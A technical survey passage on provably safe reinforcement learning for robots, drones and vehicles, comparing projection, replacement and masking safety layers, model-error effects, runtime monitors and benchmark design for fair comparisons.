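These multiples would probably be lower for other tasks, because a pendulum takes very little time to simulate. A layer that takes 3.5 milliseconds per step makes training take 4.5 times as long if simulation and learning take 1 millisecond per step, but only 1.18 times as long if they take 20 milliseconds. The pendulum also has a single input, so its safe actions form an interval. If the safe set is stored as walls, one division per wall gives the limits on the input, and projection reduces to clipping. The experiment instead used CVXPY, a general modelling tool that suits prototypes better than fast control, so a custom program could remove much of the measured overhead.

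A safety layer can also shorten training enough to offset its computing time. On Kochdumper and colleagues' drone, the agent with the layer converged after 400,000 steps, while an agent penalized for violations needed 2 million. At 4 milliseconds per step, the solver adds about 27 minutes to the shorter run, so the layer saves time overall if simulation and learning take more than 1 millisecond per step. An agent that ignored the limits also converged after 400,000 steps, so the layer saves steps only compared with learning from a penalty.

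### Solving many projections at once

Training time depends heavily on whether the projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the program solves one projection problem per simulated step. If it is part of the policy, an off-policy algorithm such as TD3 needs the corrected action for every record in a training batch. With batches of 256, each critic update takes 256 projections, and each actor update takes another 256, with derivatives. This helps explain why the versions with projection in the policy trained so slowly in the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, and why Kasaura and colleagues found differentiable layers too slow for their larger robots.

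Graphics processors suit batches of projections because they apply the same operation to many sets of numbers at once. The projections in a batch usually have the same number of variables and constraints and differ only in their values. Mixed-integer projections are less suitable because each one can need a different search.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients* points to two tools from the group behind CVXPY that could reduce the overhead. One is a parallel interior-point solver, and the other, CVXPYgen, generates a dedicated C solver for a given type of problem. The paper doesn't time either tool, so it doesn't show how much of the four- to tenfold increase they would remove.

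The two tools may also help at different stages. Training benefits from solving many projections per second, whereas a machine in use must solve one projection before a deadline. A processor that solves 1,000 projections together in 50 milliseconds provides 20,000 per second for training, but it is too slow for a drone that needs its next command within 20 milliseconds.

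## When the model behind the proof is wrong

The proof for the cart on the rail assumes that the wind never exceeds 0.1. If the layer sends the cart to 0.4 and a gust of 0.2 follows, the cart ends up at 0.6 and leaves the rail, even though the layer worked as designed. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe reinforcement learning needs a conformant model of the system, and that without one only methods with weaker assurances remain.

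### Conformant models

A model is conformant if it covers all the safety-relevant behavior of the real system. It has to allow for random variation, such as wind, and for facts the engineer doesn't know, such as the exact mass of a load. It doesn't have to be accurate in detail. The formula x + a + w leaves out wheel slip and motor lag, but it is still conformant if the combined effect of slip, lag and wind on the cart's position stays within the range of w. A verifier can therefore use a much simpler model than a simulator does.

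Engineers can check a model against recorded data. Suppose the cart starts at 0.1, the layer commands a move of 0.2 and the cart arrives at 0.36. The model without wind predicts 0.3, so the error is 0.06. In a second record the cart starts at 0.3, the command is -0.4 and the cart arrives at -0.18, an error of -0.08. Both errors fall within the range of a model that allows w between -0.1 and 0.1, but a range of -0.05 to 0.05 is too narrow for either.

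Reachset conformance is a test of whether the set of outputs the model can reach encloses every measurement so far. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, apply it to robots that touch objects, whose motion changes abruptly on contact. Their model uses simple linear equations before and after contact. A program fits the parameters of these equations together with the uncertainty needed to enclose the recorded behaviour, in both the motion and the moment of switching. They tested the method on two robots with three degrees of freedom and report that it substantially reduces the testing effort.

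A bound that encloses all past measurements may not enclose future ones. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, the next error exceeds all n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). After 500 recorded steps that is about 0.2% per step, or on average about two steps in an episode of 1,000. An engineer can add a margin for this, but a margin based on dry roads may be too small for wet ones, however many dry kilometres the engineer records.

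Changing the type of filter doesn't avoid the problem. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reviews filters based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions and predictive control, and notes that all three depend on a mathematical model. It lists deriving, fitting and verifying such models among the most time-consuming tasks in designing safety-critical controllers.

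### What a braking error costs

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) use a computer-checked proof for a car approaching an obstacle. The proof requires the gap to exceed v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v with braking force B.

Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s and the engineer assumes braking of 8 m/s². The stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres, so the verifier certifies a 25-metre gap, and the car starts full braking there. If the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the squared speed at the obstacle is 400 - 2 × 6 × 25 = 100, so the car hits it at 10 m/s. Checking again at every step doesn't help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

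In general, a car that starts braking at the edge of its certified set hits the obstacle at

v × √(1 - real braking / assumed braking)

Because of the square root, small errors have large effects. Brakes that are only 4% weaker than assumed lead to an impact at 20% of the original speed, here 4 m/s.

Certifying for braking of 5 m/s² prevents the crash. The verifier then requires a gap of 40 metres, 60% longer than before, and with real braking of 6 m/s² the car stops after 33.3 metres. If the road allows only 25 metres, the car has to slow to 15.8 m/s.

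Model error is even more dangerous for unstable machines, because they can fail without moving fast. Wabersich and Taylor's example is an upright pendulum of 2 kilograms on a one-metre arm, with a motor limited to 3 newton-metres. At rest, the motor can hold it up to a tilt of about 0.15 radians. If the mass is really 2.2 kilograms, the limit is about 0.137. At rest at 0.145 radians, the heavier pendulum is inside the invariant set computed for 2 kilograms, but it falls whatever the filter does.

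### Whether the three layers fail differently

Whenever projection intervenes, it executes an action on the edge of the verified set, where any error in the model matters. Replacement and rescaling often execute actions further inside. Suppose the agent is at x = 0 on the rail and again proposes 0.8, and the wind is uniform between -0.15 and 0.15 while the verifier still assumes 0.1.

| Layer | Executed action | Chance of leaving the rail in this step |
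|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.4 | 16.7% |
| Replacement, uniform draw | Between -0.4 and 0.4 | 1.0% |
| Rescaling mask | 0.32 | 0% |
| Replacement, failsafe controller | 0 | 0% |

This argument uses a toy system with a single proposal, and it weakens once the agent has learned. If the reward favours moving right, the best verified action is 0.4 under every layer. An agent with a replacement layer can learn to propose 0.4, which passes unchanged, and an agent with the rescaling mask can propose 1, which becomes 0.4. The difference between the layers should therefore be largest early in training, when many proposals are unsafe. An intervention penalty may also help by keeping the agent away from the limit.

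The edge of the verified actions also differs from the edge of the safe states. In simulations by Dunlap and colleagues, the spacecraft travelled along the edge of its safe set under explicit failsafe replacement but not under explicit projection, so an error in the thrust value would have mattered more under replacement.

Projection can keep the system away from the edge because a barrier condition can slow its approach. The filter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* has a single parameter for this purpose. On the rail, γ serves the same purpose. With γ = 0.5, the cart moves only to 0.15 from the centre, and a wind of 0.15 is harmless.

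A gentler filter (smaller γ) copes better with an occasional gust, but it copes worse with a constant wind. Suppose the wind blows at 0.15 in every step and the agent always pushes right. The cart settles at 0.55 with γ = 1, which is 0.05 past the end of the rail, and at 0.6 with γ = 0.5. The overshoot is the excess wind divided by γ.

A proper test would run all three layers with the same verifier and the same kind of training data, raise the disturbance beyond the assumed limit and count violations. The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues tested the three layers with a common verifier, but every verified method stayed safe, as expected from the proof when the model is right, so the violation counts do not distinguish the layers.

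### Measured violations

Most measured results come from testing one filter at a time, so they can show how a filter fails but not which type of safety layer fails least. Disturbances did little damage in a test by Yang and colleagues, where the filtered agent still had a 99.0% success rate. Yuan and colleagues found that the effect of changed parameters or noise depended on what the controller had encountered in training.

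In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, the barrier filter removed all violations on the cart-pole but failed on two harder robots from Safety Gymnasium, where the learned linear model fitted the motion much less well.

| Robot | Method | Violation rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | SAC with the Koopman filter | 37.0% | 2,607 |
| Walker | SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 3.3% | 2,801 |
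| Half-cheetah | SAC | 97.9% | 7,741 |
| Half-cheetah | SAC with the Koopman filter | 82.8% | 2,290 |

On the walker, the filter halved the violation rate from the 77.8% of unprotected SAC. The constrained learner, which has no model and no filter, did far better. On the half-cheetah, the filter cut the return by 70%, and the robot was still in violation most of the time.

The filter allows for model error with a margin ρ. If h is the current barrier value, the predicted next value must be at least (1 - η)h + ρ, where η lies between 0 and 1. On the walker ρ was 0.698, which is large compared with typical values of h. With h = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the robot would have to reach 0.798 in one step, about four times as far from the edge as it is now. Its motors may not be able to do that. If they can't, the filter uses its slack variable, which lets it break the condition, and the proof no longer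 applies.

The paper also proposes that the filter is useless when a robot is deep in the unsafe region, because the right-hand side becomes negative and any action satisfies it. This doesn't follow from the formula. With h = -3 and the same η, the next value of h must be at least -0.80, which is a large step back towards safety. The slack variable seems the more likely explanation there too.

A margin large enough to cover the model's error can still be useless if it makes the safety condition too hard to meet. A larger margin would make this worse, so the remedy is a better model.

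Model errors are usually smaller when engineers know the machine's physics well. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a real quadrotor that received a constant command to fly forward at 1 m/s through a hallway full of obstacles. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end and hovered, and the original constraints held throughout. The paper also reports minor violations, apparently of the filter's own combined safety function, and attributes them to modelling errors and observations that change over time. One successful flight gives little evidence of how often a worse error would occur.

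### Bounds learned from data

If the designer doesn't know how wrong the model is, data can help estimate the error. Wabersich and colleagues distinguish deterministic, robust and probabilistic corrections to a model. On the rail, a deterministic correction would learn that the wind pushes to the right by 0.03 on average and shift the prediction to match. A robust correction would add a fixed bound on the remaining error. A probabilistic correction, often a Gaussian process, would give a bound that holds with a chosen confidence, so the safety guarantee would also become probabilistic.

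*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the condition under which a margin is large enough. Its projection filter tightens the discrete-time barrier condition by a margin c:

h(f̂(x, u)) - c ≥ (1 - γ)h(x)

Here f̂ is the nominal model. The paper defines a barrier loss, which measures how much the model's error affects the true condition at each step. If the loss is at most c, the true barrier condition holds. On the rail, with a nominal model that leaves out the wind, the loss at the right-hand end equals the wind, so c = 0.1 is enough as long as no gust exceeds 0.1. The paper certifies margins with e-values, a measure of statistical evidence that stays valid even if an engineer checks it after every new observation.

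A uniform margin lowers reward everywhere, even far from danger. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) applies the full margin only near the edge of the safe set. Its filter blends two designs with a weight β. At β = 0 it keeps an ideal reference model safe, and at β = 1 it keeps the real machine safe under the worst parameter errors. Near the edge, β is always 1. This fits the argument about edges, but the filter still requires a bound on the parameter error.

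Adaptive control, the tradition behind this filter, also requires the form of the uncertainty to be known in advance. An adaptive controller can learn an unknown mass if mass appears in its equations, but it has no parameter for a loose wheel. Brunke and colleagues add that adaptive controllers tend to overfit to the latest observations and are not generally guaranteed to converge to the true parameters. Robust control avoids this by using one controller designed for every disturbance within a known bound, which again raises the question of where the bound comes from.

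Another option is to learn the limit on actions directly. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) compares such a filter with an indirect one that relies on both a model and a learned barrier function. The direct filter had a significantly higher safety rate, which the paper attributes to the errors of the model and the barrier function adding up in the indirect version. That explanation is plausible, but the safety rate is only a measured result, and the direct filter gives no proof for states outside its data.

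These bounds all concern the machine's motion, but the sensors can also be wrong. Wabersich and colleagues assume continuous, direct measurements of the state, and Brunke and colleagues leave state estimation out of their survey. On the rail, a position sensor that reads 0.05 too far to the left is as harmful as 0.05 of extra wind to the right.

### Monitors that check the model at run time

A layer can also check for signs that the model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, derive two monitors from a computer-checked proof. The controller monitor tests whether an action is verified in the current state. The model monitor tests whether the model allows the last transition (the previous state, the action and the new state).

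At each step the program first runs the model monitor. If the last transition fits the model, the program masks all but the verified actions. If it doesn't, the program allows any action, because the proof gives no reason to prefer verified actions once the model has failed. A driver on ice might do better with an action that the dry-road model forbids. But nothing leads an untrained agent to that action, and a designer with a trustworthy failsafe controller would probably rather use the controller.

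Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise controller with three actions: brake, accelerate and keep the current relative speed. When the model was correct, the trained policies did not crash from any of about 12,800 starting states, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,000. They then made the simulator shorten the gap between the cars by two units at random moments. After a model failure, a second version of the method rewarded the agent for returning to states that the model describes.

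| Probability of a disturbance | Crashes, mask lifted | Crashes, mask lifted and reward for returning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Crashes rose roughly in proportion to the disturbances but remained rare. The low crash rate is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because at the 5% level the car braked so much that it lost the car ahead in 96% to 98% of the starting states, which left plenty of room for a two-unit error. The gap between the two versions is also small for counts of this size.

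A monitor detects a wrong model only after the machine's behaviour has differed from the model's predictions. In the braking example, after a tenth of a second the car's speed has fallen by 0.6 m/s instead of the predicted 0.8, so a monitor could raise the alarm almost at once. With a 25-metre gap, that is still too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A monitor therefore needs some safety margin, or a chance to observe the brakes before the car has to rely on them.

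### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method starts with several models. The agent may take only actions verified under all of them, and the program discards any model that an observed transition contradicts.

For example, the program might have three candidates for the car's braking, 8, 6 and 5 m/s². To be safe under all three at 20 m/s, the car must keep the longest of the three gaps, 40 metres. If it then brakes hard once on an empty road and slows at 6 m/s², the program discards the other two candidates and the required gap falls to 33.3 metres.

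The safety proof is again by induction. The accurate model is in the set at the start, and no observation can contradict it, so it stays in the set. The algorithm verifies every executed action under all remaining models, including the accurate one. An active version picks actions that tell the models apart. If every wrong model can be exposed in every state by some action that is safe under all models, the set shrinks to the accurate model with probability one. This condition is demanding. For example, no action taken while a car is parked reveals how well its brakes work.

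Candidate models can come from systematically changing one verified model and updating its proof to match each change. Fulton and Platzer's library can fill in an unknown parameter, add a disturbance term or turn a static obstacle into a moving one. It can also learn linear equations of motion from earlier runs and generate a controller along with its proof.

In their main experiment, the simulator multiplied the cruise controller's acceleration by an unknown factor, which it drew at random for each episode and then kept constant. The method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, avoided 204 crashes that occurred with the 2018 method, and earned more reward. This shows the value of identifying the right model quickly, but the experiment always included the right model among the candidates.

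If the real brakes deliver 4 m/s², all three candidate models are wrong, and the theorem does not apply. The published algorithm permits every action that is safe under all remaining models, so once it has discarded the last model, it permits every action, even though this is when the designer knows least about the car. Switching to a failsafe action when no models remain would be more cautious, although the proof that the failsafe is safe would also depend on a model.

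Sensor noise can empty the set in the same way if the candidates don't allow for it. The implementation adds a smaller gap, because Fulton and Platzer translated the monitoring conditions into Python by hand. They point to a verified compiler that would remove that step.

### Reachable sets without a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* uses no equations of motion. Before training, the robot takes random actions for 500 time steps in an empty space, and a program records the results. To predict the next states during use, the program fits a linear model to the data around the current state and the planned action. It then enlarges the prediction by the fit's largest errors on the data, the noise bound and an allowance for gaps between the data points.

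That allowance is Lδ/2 for each state variable. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the motion can change as the state and action change, and every possible state and action has a recorded neighbour within distance δ. With L = 2 and δ = 0.1, the predicted set grows by 0.1 in each direction at every step. If the true motion changes faster than L allows, the predicted set can miss real states.

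The program estimates L from the same recordings. An estimate from samples tends to be too low, because the steepest change may lie between them. The paper assumes there are enough data to bound L and δ, and finds 500 steps sufficient in practice, but gives no formal analysis. For its simplest robot, a point mass, the motion depends on two velocities and two accelerations. An even grid of 500 points would have fewer than five values for each of these four variables, so the method's success may be partly due to how smooth the motion is.

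The black-box layer had no collisions in any of four simulated tasks. In the hardest, a six-rotor drone had to pass ten checkpoints among obstacles in a steady wind.

| Method | Collisions, six-rotor drone in wind |
|---|---|
| Black-box reachability layer | 0% |
| RTS, the reachability layer that samples nearby safe plans | 2% |
| SafeLayer | 7% |
| SAILR, which learns when to intervene | 14% |
| TD3 without a layer | 63% |

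RTS and SafeLayer had no collisions in the other three tasks. The paper's text lists them among the methods without collisions, but its figures for the drone contradict this. The 2% for RTS would be expected if the wind exceeded the error its reachable sets allow for, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

The black-box layer had collected its 500 steps in the same wind, constant in speed and direction. The result therefore shows that recorded data can replace a model when conditions stay the same. The proof requires the recordings to represent the robot's behaviour at run time, and the method neither handles sudden changes in the noise nor updates its recordings during use. It also assumes accurate perception and stationary obstacles. Collecting the data in calm air and then flying the drone in wind would be a much harder test.

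## Why few studies compare across the two communities

Krasowski and colleagues searched Scopus and IEEE Xplore for papers on safe, verified, formal or shielded reinforcement learning and found 620. Screening titles and abstracts left 160, and close reading left 47 provably safe methods. They describe only four of these that compare layers with one another. Brosowsky and Wang each tested masking against projection in driving, Ceusters tested two substitutes for unsafe actions in an energy system, and Bettina Könighofer and colleagues (2020) found that shields improved learning under both replacement and masking. None compared all three types.

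The search required the word "learning" in the title, so it mostly covers the machine learning side. For example, it would have missed the comparison of four spacecraft filters by Dunlap and colleagues, whose title doesn't include the word.

Adaptive cruise control shows why readers can't directly compare results from separate papers. Excluding the survey's own experiments, it is the only task in the table of general methods that appears under replacement, projection and masking. The replacement study used finite states and actions, a shield built from temporal logic, and an intervention penalty. The projection study used continuous states and actions, a control barrier function, and the safe action tuple. The masking studies used continuous states, a short list of actions, a computer-checked proof, and the naive tuple. A difference in their results could come from any of these choices.

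Researchers do compare methods within one family. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tests how safe several shields for finite systems are and how much they permit. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three filters that rely on a backup controller. There are several more obstacles to comparing methods across the two communities.

### Different inputs and different promises

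A control barrier function or a predictive filter needs equations of motion and constraints written as formulas, but the usual benchmarks for constrained learning provide a simulator and a cost signal instead. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, a robot incurs a cost when it touches a pillar or enters a hazardous area. A learning algorithm can use that signal to improve later behavior, but a safety layer needs the pillar's position and the robot's braking distance before the robot reaches the pillar.

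The two communities also define success differently. According to *CRAX*, the most common experimental setting limits the expected sum of discounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to that sum. A policy that crashes at step 500 of every episode would therefore meet a limit of 0.01, though a control engineer would call it unsafe. A verified layer allows no violations if its model is right, so it gains nothing from a cost allowance that other methods can use to increase reward.

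Even the word "cost" causes confusion, because in Safety-Gymnasium it measures unsafe behaviour, while in safe-control-gym it usually measures tracking error and control effort, which makes it the negative of the reward.

### One safety function for every layer

The three layers need the verifier's output in different forms. A program that only accepts or rejects single actions works unchanged in a replacement layer, but a quadratic program or a continuous mask can't use it. Krasowski and colleagues solved this by computing one explicit invariant set for all three layers, which limited their comparison to small systems. They add that safety is usually specific to an application, so methods from different applications are hard to compare.

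If each safety layer uses its own safe set, a comparison may measure differences between the sets rather than between the layers. For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tests the same projection, built into the policy, with two backup policies, one designed by hand and one trained by reinforcement learning. The method finds its safe set by simulating the backup policy from the current state and checking that the system reaches a small certified region without breaking a limit.

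One task was to steer a vehicle along a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre line. With the same type of layer, the learned backup enlarged the measured safe set from 23% to 33% of the region tested, and the sideways tracking error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres.

A benchmark could avoid this problem by including a safe set with each task, but studies in this field generally build their own. Krasowski and colleagues computed theirs, Thumm and colleagues derived theirs from reachability analysis, and Oh and colleagues trained neural networks. This suggests that ready-made sets are scarce for standard tasks. Changing a task can also easily invalidate its safe set. When Yun and colleagues added two side walls to a drone task that already had a ceiling, they had to redesign the certified region and its controller and retrain the policies.

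### Expertise on both sides

A researcher who wants to run both kinds of method has to write a correct verifier and also train a neural network well, and few people do both routinely. Pranger and Könighofer report that Tempest, the only tool they know of for synthesising shields in systems with random behaviour, ran mainly from the command line, while most reinforcement learning experiments run in Python. Users had to read its output into their own programs by hand. They also had to describe the environment in PRISM, a modelling language that many reinforcement learning researchers don't know.

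Tuning is just as much of a problem, because a baseline's results depend on the skill of the person who sets it up. Yun and colleagues also tested a barrier filter on a drone that flies a vertical loop under a ceiling. The drone's rotation affects its height less directly than its thrust does, and with the barrier they chose, the filter could correct only the thrust. The drone's position error was 3.71 metres with the filter and 0.59 metres with their own method. They give reasons for choosing that barrier, but a specialist in barrier functions might have found a better one.

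### Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym

Yuan and colleagues built safe-control-gym to make comparisons across the two communities easier, and Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium to test constrained learners. Both use the standard reinforcement learning interface, in which a program sends an action and receives an observation and a reward.

| Feature | Safety-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym |
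|---|---|---|
| Machines | Point, car, racecar, four-legged robots, robot hands, teams of agents | Cart-pole, drones moving in one or two dimensions |
| Tasks | Reach goals, press buttons, push boxes, circle, run | Hold a position, follow a path |
| Equations of motion | Not among the listed features | Symbolic formulas |
| Constraints | Costs for contact, forbidden areas or speed | Formulas for limits on states and inputs |
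| Disturbances | Moving obstacles | Noise, steps and impulses on commands and measurements, changed masses and lengths, outside forces |
| Observations | Sensor readings or camera images | The system's state and its target |
| Supplied methods | 16 safe learning algorithms | Classical controllers, learners and safety filters |

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers safe-control-gym the most suitable benchmark for these methods. It notes that MuJoCo, the physics engine used by most of Safety-Gymnasium, has no built-in way to write constraints as formulas or inject disturbances systematically, and includes no reference controllers.

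On safe-control-gym, a certified layer still needs an invariant set. A limit on the drone's tilt is not one, because a drone within the limit may be rotating too fast to stop before exceeding it. The engineer also has to choose bounded disturbances. In their robustness test, Yuan and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the command. Such noise is unbounded, so a hard guarantee would require truncating it. The proof also needs a small margin for differences between the formulas and the simulator's physics engine.

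Safety-Gymnasium requires more work. In its Circle task, a layer could use the robot's position, speed and maximum deceleration to brake before the wall, but the engineer would have to work out that deceleration from the simulator. A value measured in the older Safety Gym might be wrong, because Ji and colleagues changed the parameters of the point and car robots to stop them oscillating.

The layer would also need the exact positions of obstacles, which the agent may only sense indirectly, and a bound on how fast moving obstacles can travel. A moving obstacle might hit a robot that has already stopped, so a proof would probably have to exclude collisions that the robot doesn't cause, though the simulator would still count them as costs. If the agent sees only camera images, the layer would have to take the state from the simulator or rely on a verified vision system.

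### Is it fair to give one method the model?

A verified layer uses knowledge that a constrained learner usually lacks. Critics can argue that an experiment comparing the two mostly measures the value of that knowledge rather than the algorithm. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this when they attribute the data efficiency of their learning-based controller largely to its prior model. Krasowski and colleagues describe not needing an explicit model as the main advantage of soft constraints, and a test on a system with known equations does not measure that advantage.

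Defenders can reply that the method is designed to use a model. Without a model there is no proof, so removing it would mean testing a different method. An engineer who builds a drone usually knows its mass and the thrust of its motors, and has no reason to ignore them. Yuan and colleagues extended the standard interface so that a learner could receive such prior knowledge.

Yun and colleagues' comparison shows how much this matters. The layers in their experiments relied on known equations of motion without random disturbances, while the learners used no equations. The learners were SAC with a low or high penalty for violations, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. Each method had ten training runs, and each trained agent flew or drove 1,000 test episodes. The table gives errors in metres, where lower is better.

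| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| SAC, Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Switch to a backup controller | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
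| Projection, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Projection, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The new method clearly did best overall. But SAC with a high penalty tracked the drone's path better than three of the four safety layers, and its worst violation of the ceiling was 4 millimetres. That is a strong result for a method with no model, though there is no proof that its violations will stay that small.

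CPO's error of 10.62 metres on a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres means that it hardly learned the task, so the result is little evidence of what a well-tuned constrained learner could do. The switching layer's failures on the vehicle are more informative, because it is one of the provably safe methods and still broke the limits in 2.2% of episodes. Yun and colleagues link these failures to running it with commands that change only at fixed intervals.

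Whether the model gives the safety layer an unfair advantage depends on the purpose of the experiment. If an engineer has a model and wants to know which method to use, the learner should have the model too, in whatever form it can use. One form is a simulator, where crashes do no real damage and so shouldn't count against the learner. If the aim is to find out which algorithm learns better from the same information, comparing a layer that has exact equations with a learner that has only a cost signal can't answer the question.

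### What recent tools make easier

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a shielding library that connects Tempest to the standard reinforcement learning interface through two wrappers, one for masking and one for replacement. The user must supply a PRISM model of the environment, a safety property, a risk limit and a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model.

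The library also removes the modelling work for one family of tasks. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and opponents. A single command writes the PRISM model, so no translation function is needed. The model assumes that any opponents act as harmfully as possible, so the guarantee covers their worst behaviour.

Pranger and Könighofer trained PPO on two grids, with five runs per setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, slipping sideways with probability 0.1. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach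 the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

These runs only compare shielded with unshielded learning, but the library would make it easy to compare masking with replacement. Both wrappers use the same stored risks, so a researcher could switch between them without changing the safety function, but would still need to choose and report the fallback action for replacement. The library has no projection wrapper, and because its models are finite, a cart-pole or drone would first need a finite approximation accurate enough for the proof to hold.

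Faster simulation helps with tuning the learners, which is the other half of the problem. CRAX runs its 3D tasks on GPUs because simulation on CPUs is often the bottleneck in training. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could supply the derivatives their layer needs without hand-written equations, but they leave this to future work.

### What a fair comparison has to fix and report

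A fair comparison should first state what information each method is given. To find which method an engineer should use, the comparison should give every method the same model with the same errors, let the learner train in that model, and count violations only on a separate test system that stands in for the real machine. All methods should start from the same states, inside the safe set, and choose actions from the same continuous range or the same list.

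All layers in a comparison should use the same safety function, and the report should say how much that function permits. On the vehicle, Yun and colleagues compared a version of their learned set with the largest possible safe set, computed numerically, and found that it covered 98% of that set on the slice they examined. This measurement is possible only for small systems, but without it, readers can't tell whether a poor result comes from the layer or from a cautious verifier.

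The learning tuple and the intervention penalty need the same treatment, because they can change results as much as the layer does. Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts, and researchers should choose settings on different random seeds from those in the final test. For eight methods on one task, testing 20 settings per method on three seeds each and then doing ten final runs per method takes 560 training runs. If each run took 4.35 hours, as the main training phase did for Yun and colleagues' vehicle, one graphics processor would need more than 100 days.

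The baselines should include a constrained learner, a classical controller that uses the same model, and the backup controller running alone. Running the backup alone shows how much of a layer's score comes from it.

Yun and colleagues' tables are a good model for reporting because they separate safety from tracking and give an average over the middle half of the training runs, with a 95% confidence interval. The intervals matter because a single run can be unrepresentative. On the drone, the typical run of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 64.3% of episodes, but the interval ran from 19% to 100%. The tables also list the worst violation. On the vehicle, CPO was safe in more episodes than the Lagrangian version, but its worst excursion beyond the lane was 76.94 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for the Lagrangian version.

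Their main tables cover only trained agents. A full comparison would also report violations during training and test each agent with its safety layer on and off. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection after training the drone, no episode was safe. When they added it only after training, all episodes were safe but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. A full comparison would also report the average and longest computing time per step, and list computation done before training separately.
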